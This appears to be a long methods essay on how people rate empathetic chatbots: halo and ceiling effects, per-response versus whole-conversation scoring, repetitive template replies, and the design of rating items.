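Evidence also suggests that the workers told the questions apart. The human replies scored 4.55 for relevance, 0.57 above the best system in that table, but they beat the best system for empathy by only 0.16. If workers had given one overall mark three times, these gaps should have been about the same.

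The results in *CAB* also suggest that fluency measures something different from empathy. Across its six systems, the correlation between empathy and relevance is about 0.87, but between empathy and fluency it is only about 0.26. The CAB model ranked first for empathy and relevance but fourth for fluency. However, the low correlation with fluency is weak evidence, because there were only six systems and their fluency scores all lay between 4.24 and 4.40.

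All these figures compare averages for whole systems, which can match even when the scores for individual replies differ. Suppose a worker gives one of a system's replies a 5 for empathy and a 2 for relevance, and gives the next one a 2 and a 5. Both averages are 3.5, so they don't show that the worker rated the two qualities differently on each reply.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, looked for the halo effect in newer ratings. They had 124 people on Prolific rate a total of 200 conversations, in which one person recommended films to another, on 18 five-point items. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell together so closely that they looked like a single judgement. Items about accuracy, usefulness and ease of use formed another tight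 group. Müller and colleagues call this a pronounced halo effect.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because someone who understands what kind of film a person wants will usually make more accurate suggestions and leave them more satisfied. The study can't distinguish this from a halo effect because it had no independent measure of recommendation quality. Rapport and humanness, the items closest to empathy, did correlate less with the others. But they were also among the items on which raters agreed least, and noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything, so noise may explain part of their apparent independence.

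Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment that shows some raters "No wonder. Packing her things means saying goodbye all over again" and others the same reply with three spelling mistakes. Both versions express the same empathy, so a lower empathy score for the misspelt one would mean that the spelling had affected how raters judged empathy.

### Fluency near the top of the scale

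Fluency was the least informative of the three questions even in 2019. Fifteen of the sixteen systems averaged above 4, and the best reached 4.65, almost as high as the human score. An average of 4.65 means that at least 65% of the ratings were 5s, because the rest were 4 at most. Raters who have given one reply the top score cannot rate a better one higher, which is called a *ceiling effect*.

The ceiling effect in fluency ratings also hides faults. *CAB* quotes MoEL's reply to someone excited about taking their children to Disneyland: "That is great! I have never been to one of my favorite." Raters in that study still gave MoEL an average fluency score of 4.24.

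*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) reports the same problem with a chatbot from the Alexa Prize. People had prepared its responses by hand, so its grammar was nearly always good and the grammar scores barely varied. They even had a slight negative correlation with overall quality. When a score barely varies, chance can decide whether its correlations are positive or negative, so this result surely doesn't mean that good grammar makes a conversation worse.

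The fluency scale works well when some of the text is bad. In *ContextBench* (2025), researchers automatically altered passages to trigger particular responses inside a language model, and some of the results read very badly. Five people rated the fluency of 80 examples from 0 to 5. They used the whole scale and agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.95 for their average rating, where 1 is perfect.

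Conversational systems in 2025 and 2026 seldom write badly enough for fluency ratings to distinguish them. Two current models will usually both score near the top, with a difference too small to be meaningful. Gaps of a point or more still appear when a recent language model is compared with a system from 2019, but they mostly reflect the older system's age.

Some researchers have responded by making the top score harder to get. *DecoupledESC* (2025), on emotional support, gave an LLM judge a fluency scale from 0 to 5. A reply that is fluent, well structured and easy to follow earns a 4, and a 5 requires "precise and elegant communication". This allows some distinction between fluent replies, but the distinction is one of style. For Dana, elegance might even be a drawback, since a polished sentence about grief can sound rehearsed.

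Raters now tend to notice differences that the three original questions don't cover directly. In *EmoStance*, 20 people made 800 blind comparisons, and the new system won 62.2% of those that had a winner. Its clearest gains were in how specific the replies were to the context and how responsive they felt. The empathy and relevance questions touch on both qualities, but only indirectly.

### Several narrow questions or one simple one?

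Lahnala and colleagues want researchers to measure concrete parts of empathy and to say which part they mean. Suppose one system only ever replies to Dana with "Reading that made me want to cry", another explains why she closes the door, and both average 3.5. Their designers need to do quite different things next, but they can't tell that from the score. The second system would score higher on a narrow item about understanding, and the first would score higher on an item about expressed concern.

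Psychologists have long measured empathy by having observers judge specific behaviours. On the Therapist Empathy Scale, for example, an observer judges whether a therapist follows the client's lead instead of pursuing their own agenda, among other behaviours. In a version for dialogue systems, observers score each item from 1 to 7. This version adds an item that therapists have less need of, which is that the system shouldn't claim experiences it can't have had, such as camomile tea helping it sleep. These items are much more precise than "did the responses show understanding", but observers apply them to a whole conversation, and some would make little sense for a single fifteen-word reply.

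Narrow items also take time to read, and terms such as "perspective-taking" need explaining to workers who may do only a single ten-minute task. If raters apply one overall impression to every item, they will give the same answer to all eighteen questions. For this reason, Müller and colleagues recommend a small core of items, while keeping the social qualities that remained distinct from the rest. Trained experts' scores on the original three items also overlap heavily, so training doesn't obviously solve the problem.

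The simple question is easier to justify when researchers want to know how ordinary people perceive a reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) had 500 people on Prolific rate a total of 593 replies to posts from people seeking support. Some replies were written by people and some by language models. Each participant saw a post and a reply and scored how appropriate and empathetic the reply was on a five-point scale. Participants needed no training, and every reply got at least four ratings.

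The study treated the answers as a single score for perceived empathy, again combining appropriateness with empathy. Its title points to the limits of such a score, since people liked the models' replies although the replies followed a template. A rater who sees a few replies to different posts is unlikely to notice the template and has no item on which to report it. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether people like a reply. But claiming that a system understood Dana requires an item about understanding, and a check that its scores can fall while scores on the other items stay high.

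## What does one score for a whole dialogue hide?

Raters can score any quality once per response or once for the whole dialogue. Scoring the whole dialogue is much faster, but the information it loses is harder to see. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, timed raters on chatbot conversations of about 30 messages. Scoring a whole conversation took a median of 2.8 minutes, compared with 19.9 minutes for scoring every response.

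### Two dialogues, one average

Suppose a system sends Dana five responses, and Tom would rate their empathy 5, 5, 5, 1 and 5 if asked about each one. He would rate another system's responses 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both sets average 4.2, but the first system was very empathetic four times and once told a grieving woman something like "I'm glad to hear that", while the second was decent throughout. Tom can't choose 4.2 on a five-point scale, so if he averages, he gives both dialogues a 4.

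*Soda-Eval*, a 2024 work on judging chatbot dialogues, uses the lowest score instead of the average, because a dialogue with a critical error can hardly be a good one. This would clearly separate Tom's two dialogues, which would score 1 and 4. But when *Soda-Eval* applied the rule, most dialogues got a 2, so the scores did little to tell them apart. The rule also penalizes long dialogues. If each response has a 10% chance of being bad, a dialogue with 5 responses has a 41% chance of containing at least one bad one, and a dialogue with 15 has a 79% chance.

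People's whole-dialogue scores seem to fall between the two rules. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a large technology company to talk to an AI system about real problems and tasks, which produced 695 conversations. After each conversation, the employee rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven aspects of empathy, then rated the system as a whole. Conversations with at least one poor reply scored 0.66 points lower overall, after adjusting for factors such as the model and the topic.

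That is more than averaging the reply scores would usually produce. The conversations had about ten replies each, and the employees thought empathy was relevant to just under half of them. If one of those four or five replies drops from a 4 to a 2, the average falls by a little over 0.4. The comparison is rough because a conversation with one poor reply may have had several. The employees had also just reread each reply before giving the overall score, so the poor one was fresh in their minds.

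Raters can also forgive a bad response when they judge the whole dialogue. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) studied systems that help people with practical tasks and found that 43% of the responses raters judged irrelevant came from dialogues that still counted as satisfactory. The overall scores alone would hide those responses.

### Which response was it?

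If Tom gives Dana's whole conversation a 3, the system's developers know that something went wrong but not where. It could have been the remark about moving companies, or a general lack of warmth. They would have to read the conversation and guess what Tom minded.

A single score can hide how a chatbot's performance changes during a dialogue. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of the chatbot BlenderBot, one with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 90 million. At each turn, a crowd worker saw a response from each version and picked the one they would prefer in a long conversation. Across all six turns, the larger version won 48% of the choices, which looks like a tie, but it won only 26% on the opening response and 62% on the sixth. It probably started badly because it was much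 less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello".

A single score can also hide an early advantage that fades. In *MATE* (2025), Hong, Choi and colleagues had young Koreans talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o through 33 questions, which became more personal over three stages. After each stage, participants rated how close they felt to the system on a seven-point scale. One group talked to the ordinary model, and another to a version that rewrote its drafts to sound more natural and to sympathise more selectively. After the first stage, closeness averaged 2.87 with the rewriting version and 2.26 with the ordinary one. By the third stage, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In interviews, some users of the rewriting version said its constant encouragement had become overwhelming.

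A rating collected only at the end would have made the two systems look similar. But closeness is not the same as empathy. The two groups (53 and 29 people) also took part in separate studies, so the early lead could be partly luck.

### First and last impressions

Averaging gives every response equal weight, but people judging a dialogue may not. Psychologists have described a *primacy effect*, in which early information shapes a judgement more than later information, and a *recency effect*, in which the latest information counts for more. The two can occur together, so that the middle counts least. The recency effect tends to be stronger when people judge immediately, while they still remember the ending well.

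Take Dana's original conversation and suppose Tom would give the three responses 5, 5 and 2. Their plain average is 4. If the last response counts double, the result is

(5 + 5 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 3.5

Had the weak response come first, the same weights would give

(2 + 5 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 4.25

The three ratings are the same, and the order alone has moved the score by three quarters of a point.

Most of the evidence from conversations with machines points to recency, with later turns affecting the overall score more than earlier ones. Smith and colleagues also had workers chat with a bot, mark each response as it arrived, and give the bot a score from 1 to 5 at the end. They used a regression to estimate how much each turn's marks contributed to predicting the final score, and later turns generally contributed more. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction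 for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, also found that later turns had more effect on the dialogue's score. In the study of task-oriented systems, a successful suggestion in the final turn mattered more than the turns before it.

*Tartan* (2018), which describes a chatbot built for the Alexa Prize, reports a model that predicted users' ratings of 15,576 conversations from the text. Its predictions were off by about 1.24 points when it saw only the second half of a conversation, 1.44 when it saw only the first half, and 1.04 when it saw the whole conversation. People often stop talking to a chatbot because it has just said something stupid, so the worst moments tend to come at the end. The second half may predict the rating better because more goes wrong there, rather than because users remember it better.

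*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found the opposite. The study collected 1,131 dialogues in which people looked for information and a hidden human played the part of the system. Ratings of single turns best predicted which of their own dialogues users would prefer when the early turns were given more weight. That makes some sense for a search, where the first question is often the one the person most wants answered. Someone like Dana, though, may not get to what is troubling her until her third message.

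No standard set of weights for the turns can correct a whole-dialogue score, but a researcher who has ratings for each response can at least check which turns mattered.

### Everyone adds up differently

A rater who scores a whole dialogue has to remember the responses, judge each one, and combine the judgements into one number. The instructions rarely explain how to combine them.

Suppose Tom, Priya and a third worker, Ben, agree that a dialogue's five responses deserve 5, 5, 5, 1 and 5 for empathy. Tom averages these and gives the dialogue a 4. Priya thinks one cruel remark ruins a conversation and gives it a 1. Ben goes by how it ended and gives it a 5. A researcher who sees only the three dialogue scores would probably conclude that the workers have very different ideas of empathy.

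*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a paper on making language models more supportive by changing their internal activity, gives some evidence that raters agree less on exchanges with several turns than on single responses. Three trained people scored 200 samples from 1 to 5 on items such as whether the emotional tone matched the situation. Agreement between two of them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.76 for single responses and 0.64 for exchanges with several turns, leaving out one troublesome item about contradictions. It was lower for the longer exchanges on every item. The paper attributes this to raters basing their judgements on different turns. That is plausible, but the longer samples were different texts and may have been harder to judge.

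Fixing the scoring rule in advance removes some of the confusion, but the choice of rule affects the results. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in a crisis, scores only the model's final response. When the researchers instead gave credit for what the model did right at any turn, it met an extra 13.5% of the criteria. A model that offers good advice early but forgets it by the end scores well only under the second rule. *DistressBench* states its rule, whereas each crowd worker who rates a whole dialogue chooses one privately.

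### Which method tells chatbots apart?

These problems would matter less if whole-dialogue scores still ranked systems correctly. To test this, Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods on four chatbots that are now long out of date. Crowd workers talked to the bots for six messages each. In two of the methods, workers rated one model at a time, and the same worker gave both ratings in one task. The worker ticked each response that seemed engaging, human-like or interesting, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

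The other three were pairwise. In one, the worker chose between two bots' responses at every turn, and the chosen response became part of the conversation. In another, the worker read two finished conversations side by side and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The last was the same, except that each bot had produced its conversation by talking to itself.

The researchers expected the large BlenderBot to beat a copy allowed to give short answers, the small version, and a model trained only on Reddit posts. They considered a method more sensitive the more often it put the large BlenderBot ahead. The table gives these win rates for the preference question and leaves out the self-talk method. For the ratings, they drew scores at random for each bot and counted how often the large BlenderBot's was higher.

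| Rival | Choosing between responses | Choosing between dialogues | Ticking each response | Scoring the whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with short answers | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Small version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit-only model | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Workers choosing between responses during a conversation could easily spot the Reddit-only model, because its replies often made little sense in context. Differences in answer length stood out when workers saw two conversations together. The 93% figure for choosing between responses slightly overstates how well that method did, because it leaves out the opening turn and counts a bot that won most turns as winning the whole conversation. Counting every choice on every turn once gives 80%.

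The whole-dialogue score did better than the ticks in all three rows, and also on the questions about humanness and interest, so rating single responses is not always more sensitive. However, workers could only tick yes or no, so a barely acceptable response counted the same as a brilliant one. Whole-dialogue scores also varied more when the researchers divided the data into batches, partly because each conversation produced only one score.

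Finch and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their raters used a five-point scale for both single responses and whole conversations. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots. Experienced annotators who hadn't taken part then scored every response and every conversation on the same eight qualities, and also chose the better of two conversations. The researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could separate with a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

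| Quality | Scoring every response | Scoring the whole dialogue | Choosing between dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of emotion | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grammar | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Overall quality | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight qualities (out of 48) | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Scoring every response was the most sensitive method overall. The pairwise method did poorly, but it had only 32 comparisons for each pair of bots, whereas Smith and colleagues had at least 191. For a fair comparison, Finch and colleagues also limited the other methods to 32 conversations per bot. But for the price of scoring every response in 32 conversations, they could have scored more than 200 whole dialogues, which might well have made whole-dialogue scoring just as sensitive.

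The emotion row matters most here, and its result is reversed. One score for the whole dialogue separated three pairs of bots, while scores for every response separated only one, possibly because these were ordinary chats in which many responses have no emotion to respond to. A rater asked how well "I like pizza too" shows understanding of someone's feelings will probably give a middling score, and fifteen such scores can obscure the one that mattered. The employees in *SENSE-7* could mark empathy as not applicable, and did so for more than half the replies. The problem should be much smaller in EmpatheticDialogues, where every conversation starts from an emotional experience.

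In this study, scores for different qualities also overlapped more when raters scored whole dialogues than when they scored each response, so the second and third questions added less information. This may be the halo effect again.

### Is a conversation more than the sum of its turns?

Smith and colleagues' case for whole-dialogue ratings is that a conversation can have qualities that no single response has, such as repetition that shows only after several turns. If so, adding up the scores for the responses will never reproduce a good judgement of the whole, and the 17 minutes are partly wasted.

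Testing this requires data with scores for both whole dialogues and single turns. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such dataset, ConTurE (Conversational Turns Evaluation). It adds ratings for all 1,006 turns of 119 written conversations between people and chatbots, which Mechanical Turk workers had already rated as whole dialogues. Three workers rated each chatbot response 0 (dislike), 1 (somewhat like) or 2 (like). The majority rating became the final score, and one of the paper's authors settled ties.

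Agreement between the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They had to rate relevance and interest with a single mark, which probably made agreement harder. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) later used GPT-4 to add separate scores to ConTurE for relevance, specificity, understandability and interest.

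The most direct test uses another collection from the same work, made up of spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot. The users rated their own conversations from 1 to 5. An experienced annotator then read each transcript, marked every response as appropriate or not, and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the annotators' marks correlated at 0.50 with their own whole-conversation scores, but at only 0.16 with the users' scores.

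Even within the annotators' own judgements, the average of the parts was a mediocre guide to the whole, accounting for about a quarter of the variation (0.50² = 0.25). Some of the rest may come from the repetition and drift that Smith and colleagues had in mind, and some surely comes from the yes-or-no marks, which treat a slightly dull answer and an insulting one in much the same way. The data can't separate these two causes. The weak link with the users' scores has further causes, since the users had heard the conversation and might have forgotten parts of it, while the annotators could reread a transcript.

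In *FineD-Eval* (2022), the programs that scored whole dialogues all correlated better with human dialogue ratings than those that scored one response at a time. DEAM, a whole-dialogue program, had an average correlation of 0.54, while MAUDE, which scored single responses, had one of −0.27. This seems to support scoring the dialogue as a whole, but the programs date from around 2020, and one that scores single responses badly will give a bad total however its scores are combined.

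Scoring every turn doesn't guarantee useful detail either. *DistressBench* had clinicians label each turn to measure whether models got worse as a conversation went on. On a scale where 0 is chance, the clinicians' agreement was about 0.03, although it reached 0.64 when they judged the final response of the same conversations against a list of criteria. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. If clinicians can't agree on how to label a turn, a crowd worker's fifteen separate scores may only look more precise than one score for the whole dialogue.

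Smith and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rating, averaging the ticks and the final score from the same conversations with suitable weights. Showing a difference between bots then took slightly less worker time than with the final score alone, and far less than with the ticks alone. Once a worker has read and marked every response, one more question about the whole conversation takes a few seconds.

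## What do ratings of single responses miss?

A score for each response shows where a conversation went wrong, but a conversation can also fail when every response is decent. Suppose a system answers Dana's message about her landlord with "I'm sorry to hear that," then gives the same answer when she mentions her mother's death and again when she describes opening and closing the bedroom door. Dana has probably given up on the system by now. But if researchers show these three replies to three different workers, each worker sees a short, suitable expression of sympathy.

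### A program with two sentences

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*. They imagine a program that checks whether a message is happy or sad and replies either "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". They argue that if many raters each judge one reply, they will always find the program empathetic, relevant and fluent. A/B tests have the same weakness, because someone who sees one reply from each system can't notice either system repeating itself.

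Nobody in the study rated a program that answers every sad story by saying it is sorry. Such a program would certainly get 5s for fluency, and probably high scores for relevance, since its reply fits almost any of them. For empathy, a careful worker might give it a 3 because it recognises that the speaker is sad but not why. A 3 would have been respectable in 2019, when Rashkin and colleagues' generative model averaged 3.25 after further training on EmpatheticDialogues.

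The 2019 task also made repetition very hard to spot. Each worker's ten examples came from ten different models, so no worker saw two replies from the same model side by side. Humans wrote the earlier Listener messages, so a model had no earlier messages of its own to repeat.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 21 empathetic systems from leading language technology conferences. By their table, 15 of the studies used rating scales and 17 used A/B tests, typically on single exchanges. (They write that every study included a human evaluation, but the table lists none for two of them.)

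### Counting the repeats

Lee and colleagues tested whether real systems behave like the imaginary one. They took the nine systems with public code that had been trained on EmpatheticDialogues, ran each on 5,255 prompts from the test conversations, and counted the distinct "templates" in its replies.

The procedure counts templates by replacing repeated phrases with placeholders. It scores every run of two or more words by multiplying the run's length by the number of times it occurs. Suppose a system's replies are "I am so sorry to hear that", "I am so sorry, stay strong" and "I am so sorry to hear the news". "I am so sorry" has four words and occurs three times, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12, and no run scores higher. A placeholder replaces it everywhere and then counts as one word. In the next round, the placeholder followed by "to hear" scores 3 × 2 = 6 and gets its own placeholder. No run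 now occurs more than once, so the procedure stops, leaving three templates.

There were also three replies before the folding, because anyone can undo the folding by putting the words back, so two different replies never become the same template. The number of templates is therefore the number of replies that differ word for word. If a system wrote both "I'm sorry to hear that" and "I am sorry to hear that", they would count as two, so the figures understate how repetitive the systems were.

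The folding is more useful for a second measure. Lee and colleagues arranged the templates in a tree, where replies that start the same way share a branch, and calculated the proportion of nodes that were placeholders for stock phrases.

| Who replied | Different replies to 5,255 prompts | Stock phrases in the tree | Different first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,201 | 13% | 407 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 23% | 759 |
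| MIME | 4,719 | 27% | 17 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 35% | 25 |
| Rashkin and colleagues' system | 2,614 | 39% | 37 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 47% | 21 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 51% | 23 |
| MoEL | 984 | 54% | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 50% | 10 |
| CEM | 795 | 52% | 23 |

On average, CEM used each of its replies for six to seven prompts. MoEL was almost as repetitive, even though human raters had preferred it to its rivals. MIME and EmoCause repeated replies far less, but every MIME reply began with one of only 17 words.

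These figures mostly describe repetition across conversations. The 5,255 prompts come from 2,547 conversations, about two from each, and a system that says the same kind sentence to seven different people may not bother any of them. Lee and colleagues also gave the systems the human Listener's earlier messages as context, so the context never included a system's own previous replies. This was hard to avoid, because the Speaker's next message answered the human Listener and might make no sense after a different reply.

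Still, a reply that fits seven stories can't contain much about any of them. Lee and colleagues also measured how rare the words in each reply were, as a rough guide to how specific the reply was. All nine systems scored below the human replies, and most scored close to the 2019 system.

### Talking to the systems

Finch and colleagues had people talk to chatbots rather than just read their replies. Before the main study, whose ratings appear above, they ran a pilot with six chatbots. Ten students of computer science or linguistics held conversations of 30 messages and rated the quality of each from 1 to 5. Four chatbots averaged between 3.3 and 4.1. CEM, chosen because its reported results in empathetic response generation were the best, averaged 1.1 over 12 conversations. The researchers dropped it, along with a chatbot designed to use factual knowledge, which had averaged 1.9.

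In the published example, a student says they have finished breakfast and are starting work, and CEM gives a decent reply, wishing them the best of luck. The student then asks what CEM is doing today, and it replies, "I am sure you will be fine!" When the student asks what it does for work, it replies, "I am sure you will do great!"

A worker rating single responses would have caught those last two, since neither answers the question. So the older ratings missed problems in CEM partly because of the contexts they used. In EmpatheticDialogues, the Speaker tells an emotional story, and a warm, vague sentence usually fits. The students chatted about whatever they liked, which CEM hadn't been trained for. The researchers also had to train their own copy of CEM because no trained version was available. The pilot covered 12 conversations and used a general question about quality, so it gives little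 evidence of how CEM would have done with a story like Dana's. But these conditions probably don't fully explain a score that close to the minimum.

### Labelling what each response does

For the main study, Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). Raters read the conversation and answer yes or no for specific behaviours in every chatbot response, instead of scoring the response from 1 to 5. Some of the 16 behaviours are faults, such as ignoring what the user just said, contradicting an earlier statement, or needlessly repeating information. Others are neutral or good, such as following up on the user's idea. Empathy has two labels, one for responses that show understanding and react appropriately to emotion and one for responses that misread it. A chatbot's results are percentages, such as the share of its responses that lack empathy.

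The first version gave raters four to nine labels at once, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.18. Raters said they couldn't keep track of so many. The researchers split the labels into eight small tasks, and among raters with a graduate-level education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also added training before each task. Raters labelled three practice conversations, saw an explanation of every mistake, and could continue only after making few enough mistakes on the third.

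In the main study, raters agreed better on most of these labels than on most five-point ratings, and the labels better predicted how the people who had talked to the chatbots rated the conversations. The labels' advantage was greatest for empathy. The label for lacking empathy showed a significant difference in five of the six pairs of chatbots and the label for showing empathy did so in three, compared with one for the five-point rating of single responses. For relevance, the five-point rating did slightly better, showing a difference in three pairs, while the labels for ignoring the user and being irrelevant each did so in two.

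Across all the qualities, the two methods were about equally sensitive: the 16 labels detected 55% of the possible differences (53 of 96), and the five-point ratings detected 54%. The case for labels therefore rests on agreement between annotators, prediction of users' opinions, and usefulness to developers. A developer who learns that a system contradicts itself in 5% of its responses knows what to fix, which an average consistency rating of 3.8 doesn't show. The researchers' recommended subset of labels also took less time, with a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation against 19.9 for the five-point ratings.

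Raters can mark a response as repetitive only if they can see the chatbot's earlier messages. In ABC-Eval, raters label single responses but can see those messages, so they would have noticed that the system told Dana three times that it was sorry.

### Do language models repeat themselves?

A recent language model would probably not give Dana the same sentence three times, but it may repeat the same tactics in different words. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* sorts the content of supportive replies into ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and sharing one's own experience.

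The study found that most replies from language models follow one pattern. They open with paraphrase and validation, sometimes after an expression of sorrow, then alternate between advice or information and more reassurance. This pattern fitted 83–90% of the replies from three models and 60–83% of those from three newer ones. Human raters gave the first three models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and the human writers 3.71, so these models scored higher on single responses despite the formula.

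The human figures depend heavily on who wrote the replies. The pattern fitted 40% of the replies from paid writers with a background in psychology but only 6% of those from Reddit users. This is partly because 68% of the Reddit replies included the writer's own experience, which the pattern doesn't allow and the first three models never included.

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* tracks the ten moves through whole conversations. The chance that a move in one reply reappeared in the next was between 0.50 and 0.56 for language models and 0.27 for people. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long out of date. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between consecutive replies would not have shown this difference, because its results were almost identical for models and people.

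Another experiment in the same work reveals more about single-response ratings. The researchers trained a small language model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, in several ways. The study's LLM judge gave each reply six scores, which the researchers combined into one score from 1 to 5.

| Who replied | Words per reply | Moves per reply | Empathy score | Chance that a move recurs in the next reply |
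|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 2.0 | 2.90 | 0.27 |
| Model told to be empathetic | 75 | 4.7 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Model trained for quality | 205 | 6.6 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Model trained for quality and variety | 170 | 4.7 | 4.67 | 0.42 |

Training a model for the quality of each reply raised its empathy score by almost a point but made it more repetitive. The two trained models have similar empathy scores but differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves, so someone who saw only those scores would have no reason to prefer either.

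Much of the repetition comes from how many moves each reply contains. If replies use two of the ten moves at random, a move in one reply has a 0.2 chance of appearing in the next. If they use 6.6 on average, the chance is 0.66. The model trained for quality was about as repetitive as chance would predict, given how many moves it used in each reply. Chance doesn't explain all the repetition, though. In the real conversations, the older models were much more likely to use a move if it had been in the previous reply, while for people this made little difference.

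Whether users mind this repetition is less certain. In 69 of Suh and colleagues' conversations, people were somewhat less willing to use a system again if it repeated its moves more (a correlation of −0.29). That was the only significant result out of eight, and with eight independent tests, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 13% of the time. Hong and colleagues have better evidence from interviews. One participant complained that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?" Others noticed over time that they got the same validation whatever they said. Scores from an automatic measure of empathy, run on single replies, didn't distinguish the 20 people who had found the system's empathy hollow or excessive from the 9 who hadn't. The groups were small, and the measure scored English translations of Korean conversations.

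Newer models still seem to rely on favourite strategies. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, counted how often people and four families of models used each of 15 support strategies. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points for people, and for the models it ranged from 71 (Llama) to 80 (GPT and Claude).

### What never gets said

Ratings of single responses miss omissions that only become clear over a whole conversation. Suppose a user named Dana has to leave her flat by the end of the month. A system could answer ten of her messages with kind remarks about her mother and earn a 5 for empathy each time, without ever asking whether she has somewhere to go.

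Some evidence suggests that models drift in this direction. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split 472 Reddit posts by people seeking support into short pieces and sent the pieces one at a time to two small open models, as if the writer were gradually telling the story. They estimated the level of user distress represented in each model's internal activity. As that estimate rose, both models gave fewer facts and explanations. Star and colleagues worry that affirmation will crowd out the guidance people ask for.

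The evidence for the decline in teaching is solid. It is less clear whether validation rises to replace it, because the effect differed between the two models and human annotators barely agreed on what counted as validation (a kappa of 0.16). The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so no one could reply by asking, for example, where they were going to live.

### Rating each response where it belongs

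The evidence favours rating every response in a full conversation, with the system's own earlier messages on the screen. A rater who sees them can mark the exact response that repeats or contradicts something. A few questions about the whole conversation can then cover what no single response reveals:

- Did the system's support change as the person's story changed?
- Did it use what the person had told it earlier?
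- By the end, had it dealt with what the person needed?

These questions need to be few and specific, because an overall empathy score would bring back the problems of memory and averaging. Suh and colleagues used a method close to this one. One of their seven aspects of empathy was "relational continuity", which covers recalling earlier details and building on them.

The main difficulty is collecting the conversations. Researchers can't build them from EmpatheticDialogues, because of the problem Lee and colleagues ran into, so they need people to talk to each system. Those people will say different things to different systems, and one system may get easier stories than another. Giving every participant the same opening situation would reduce these differences, but participants would then have to act out a story that isn't theirs.

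Rating every response is also slow, though it would take far less time for conversations as short as those in EmpatheticDialogues. Researchers who can only collect ratings of isolated responses can still use a program to count the different replies a system gives to a few thousand prompts. This requires no raters and would immediately expose a system that only ever uses two sentences.

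## How should a five-point rating task for single responses be designed?

Raamkumar and Loh recommend that people rate each response, and drafted eight questions for every response and six statements about the whole dialogue, all rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They left a trial with human raters for later work, and none seems to have appeared since. The questions are still a useful starting point because their flaws are common.

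### Fourteen untested items

In short form, the eight questions ask whether the supporter:

- reacts emotionally, or tries to mirror the person's emotions
- tries to explore the situation further
- tries to understand or interpret the situation
- sounds judgemental
- seems to lack interest or concern
- shows genuine concern
- tries to console the person
- tries to help selflessly, expecting nothing in return

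One of the six statements is that the conversation suits its intended emotion. Four are that the supporter showed enough emotion, fully understood the person's issues, put themselves in the person's position and addressed those issues, and offered a solution or suggestion. The last is that the person's distress had eased by the end.

The eight questions are worded as yes/no questions, perhaps because Raamkumar and Loh had already asked GPT-3.5 to answer yes or no on most of the same behaviours. Workers can't agree or disagree with a question like "Is the supporter attempting to console the seeker?" They would probably read "strongly agree" as "definitely yes", but a 4 could then mean that the reply consoles Dana a little, that it probably consoles her, or that it tries to console her but does it badly.

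Several items ask about two things at once. Reacting emotionally and mirroring emotions are different, and a researcher who sees a 5 can't tell which one the worker noticed. Mirroring is also odd to look for in text, since Raamkumar and Loh define it as unconsciously imitating someone's face, body language and tone of voice.

The question about selfless help requires the worker to guess a motive. One worker might reason that a program never expects anything in return, and another that the company behind it expects a subscription. Four of the questions use the word "attempting", which also makes workers judge intent. "I'm sorry to hear that" is an attempt to console Dana, so it could earn a 5 even if it does little to console her.

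Two questions run in the negative direction, so a high score is bad. If a researcher forgets this and averages all eight, a perfect reply gets six 5s and two 1s:

(6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 4

A worker who clicks "agree" on everything without reading produces an average of 4, the same as a perfect reply. Subtracting the scores for negatively worded statements from 6 raises the perfect reply's average to 5 and lowers the careless worker's to 3.5.

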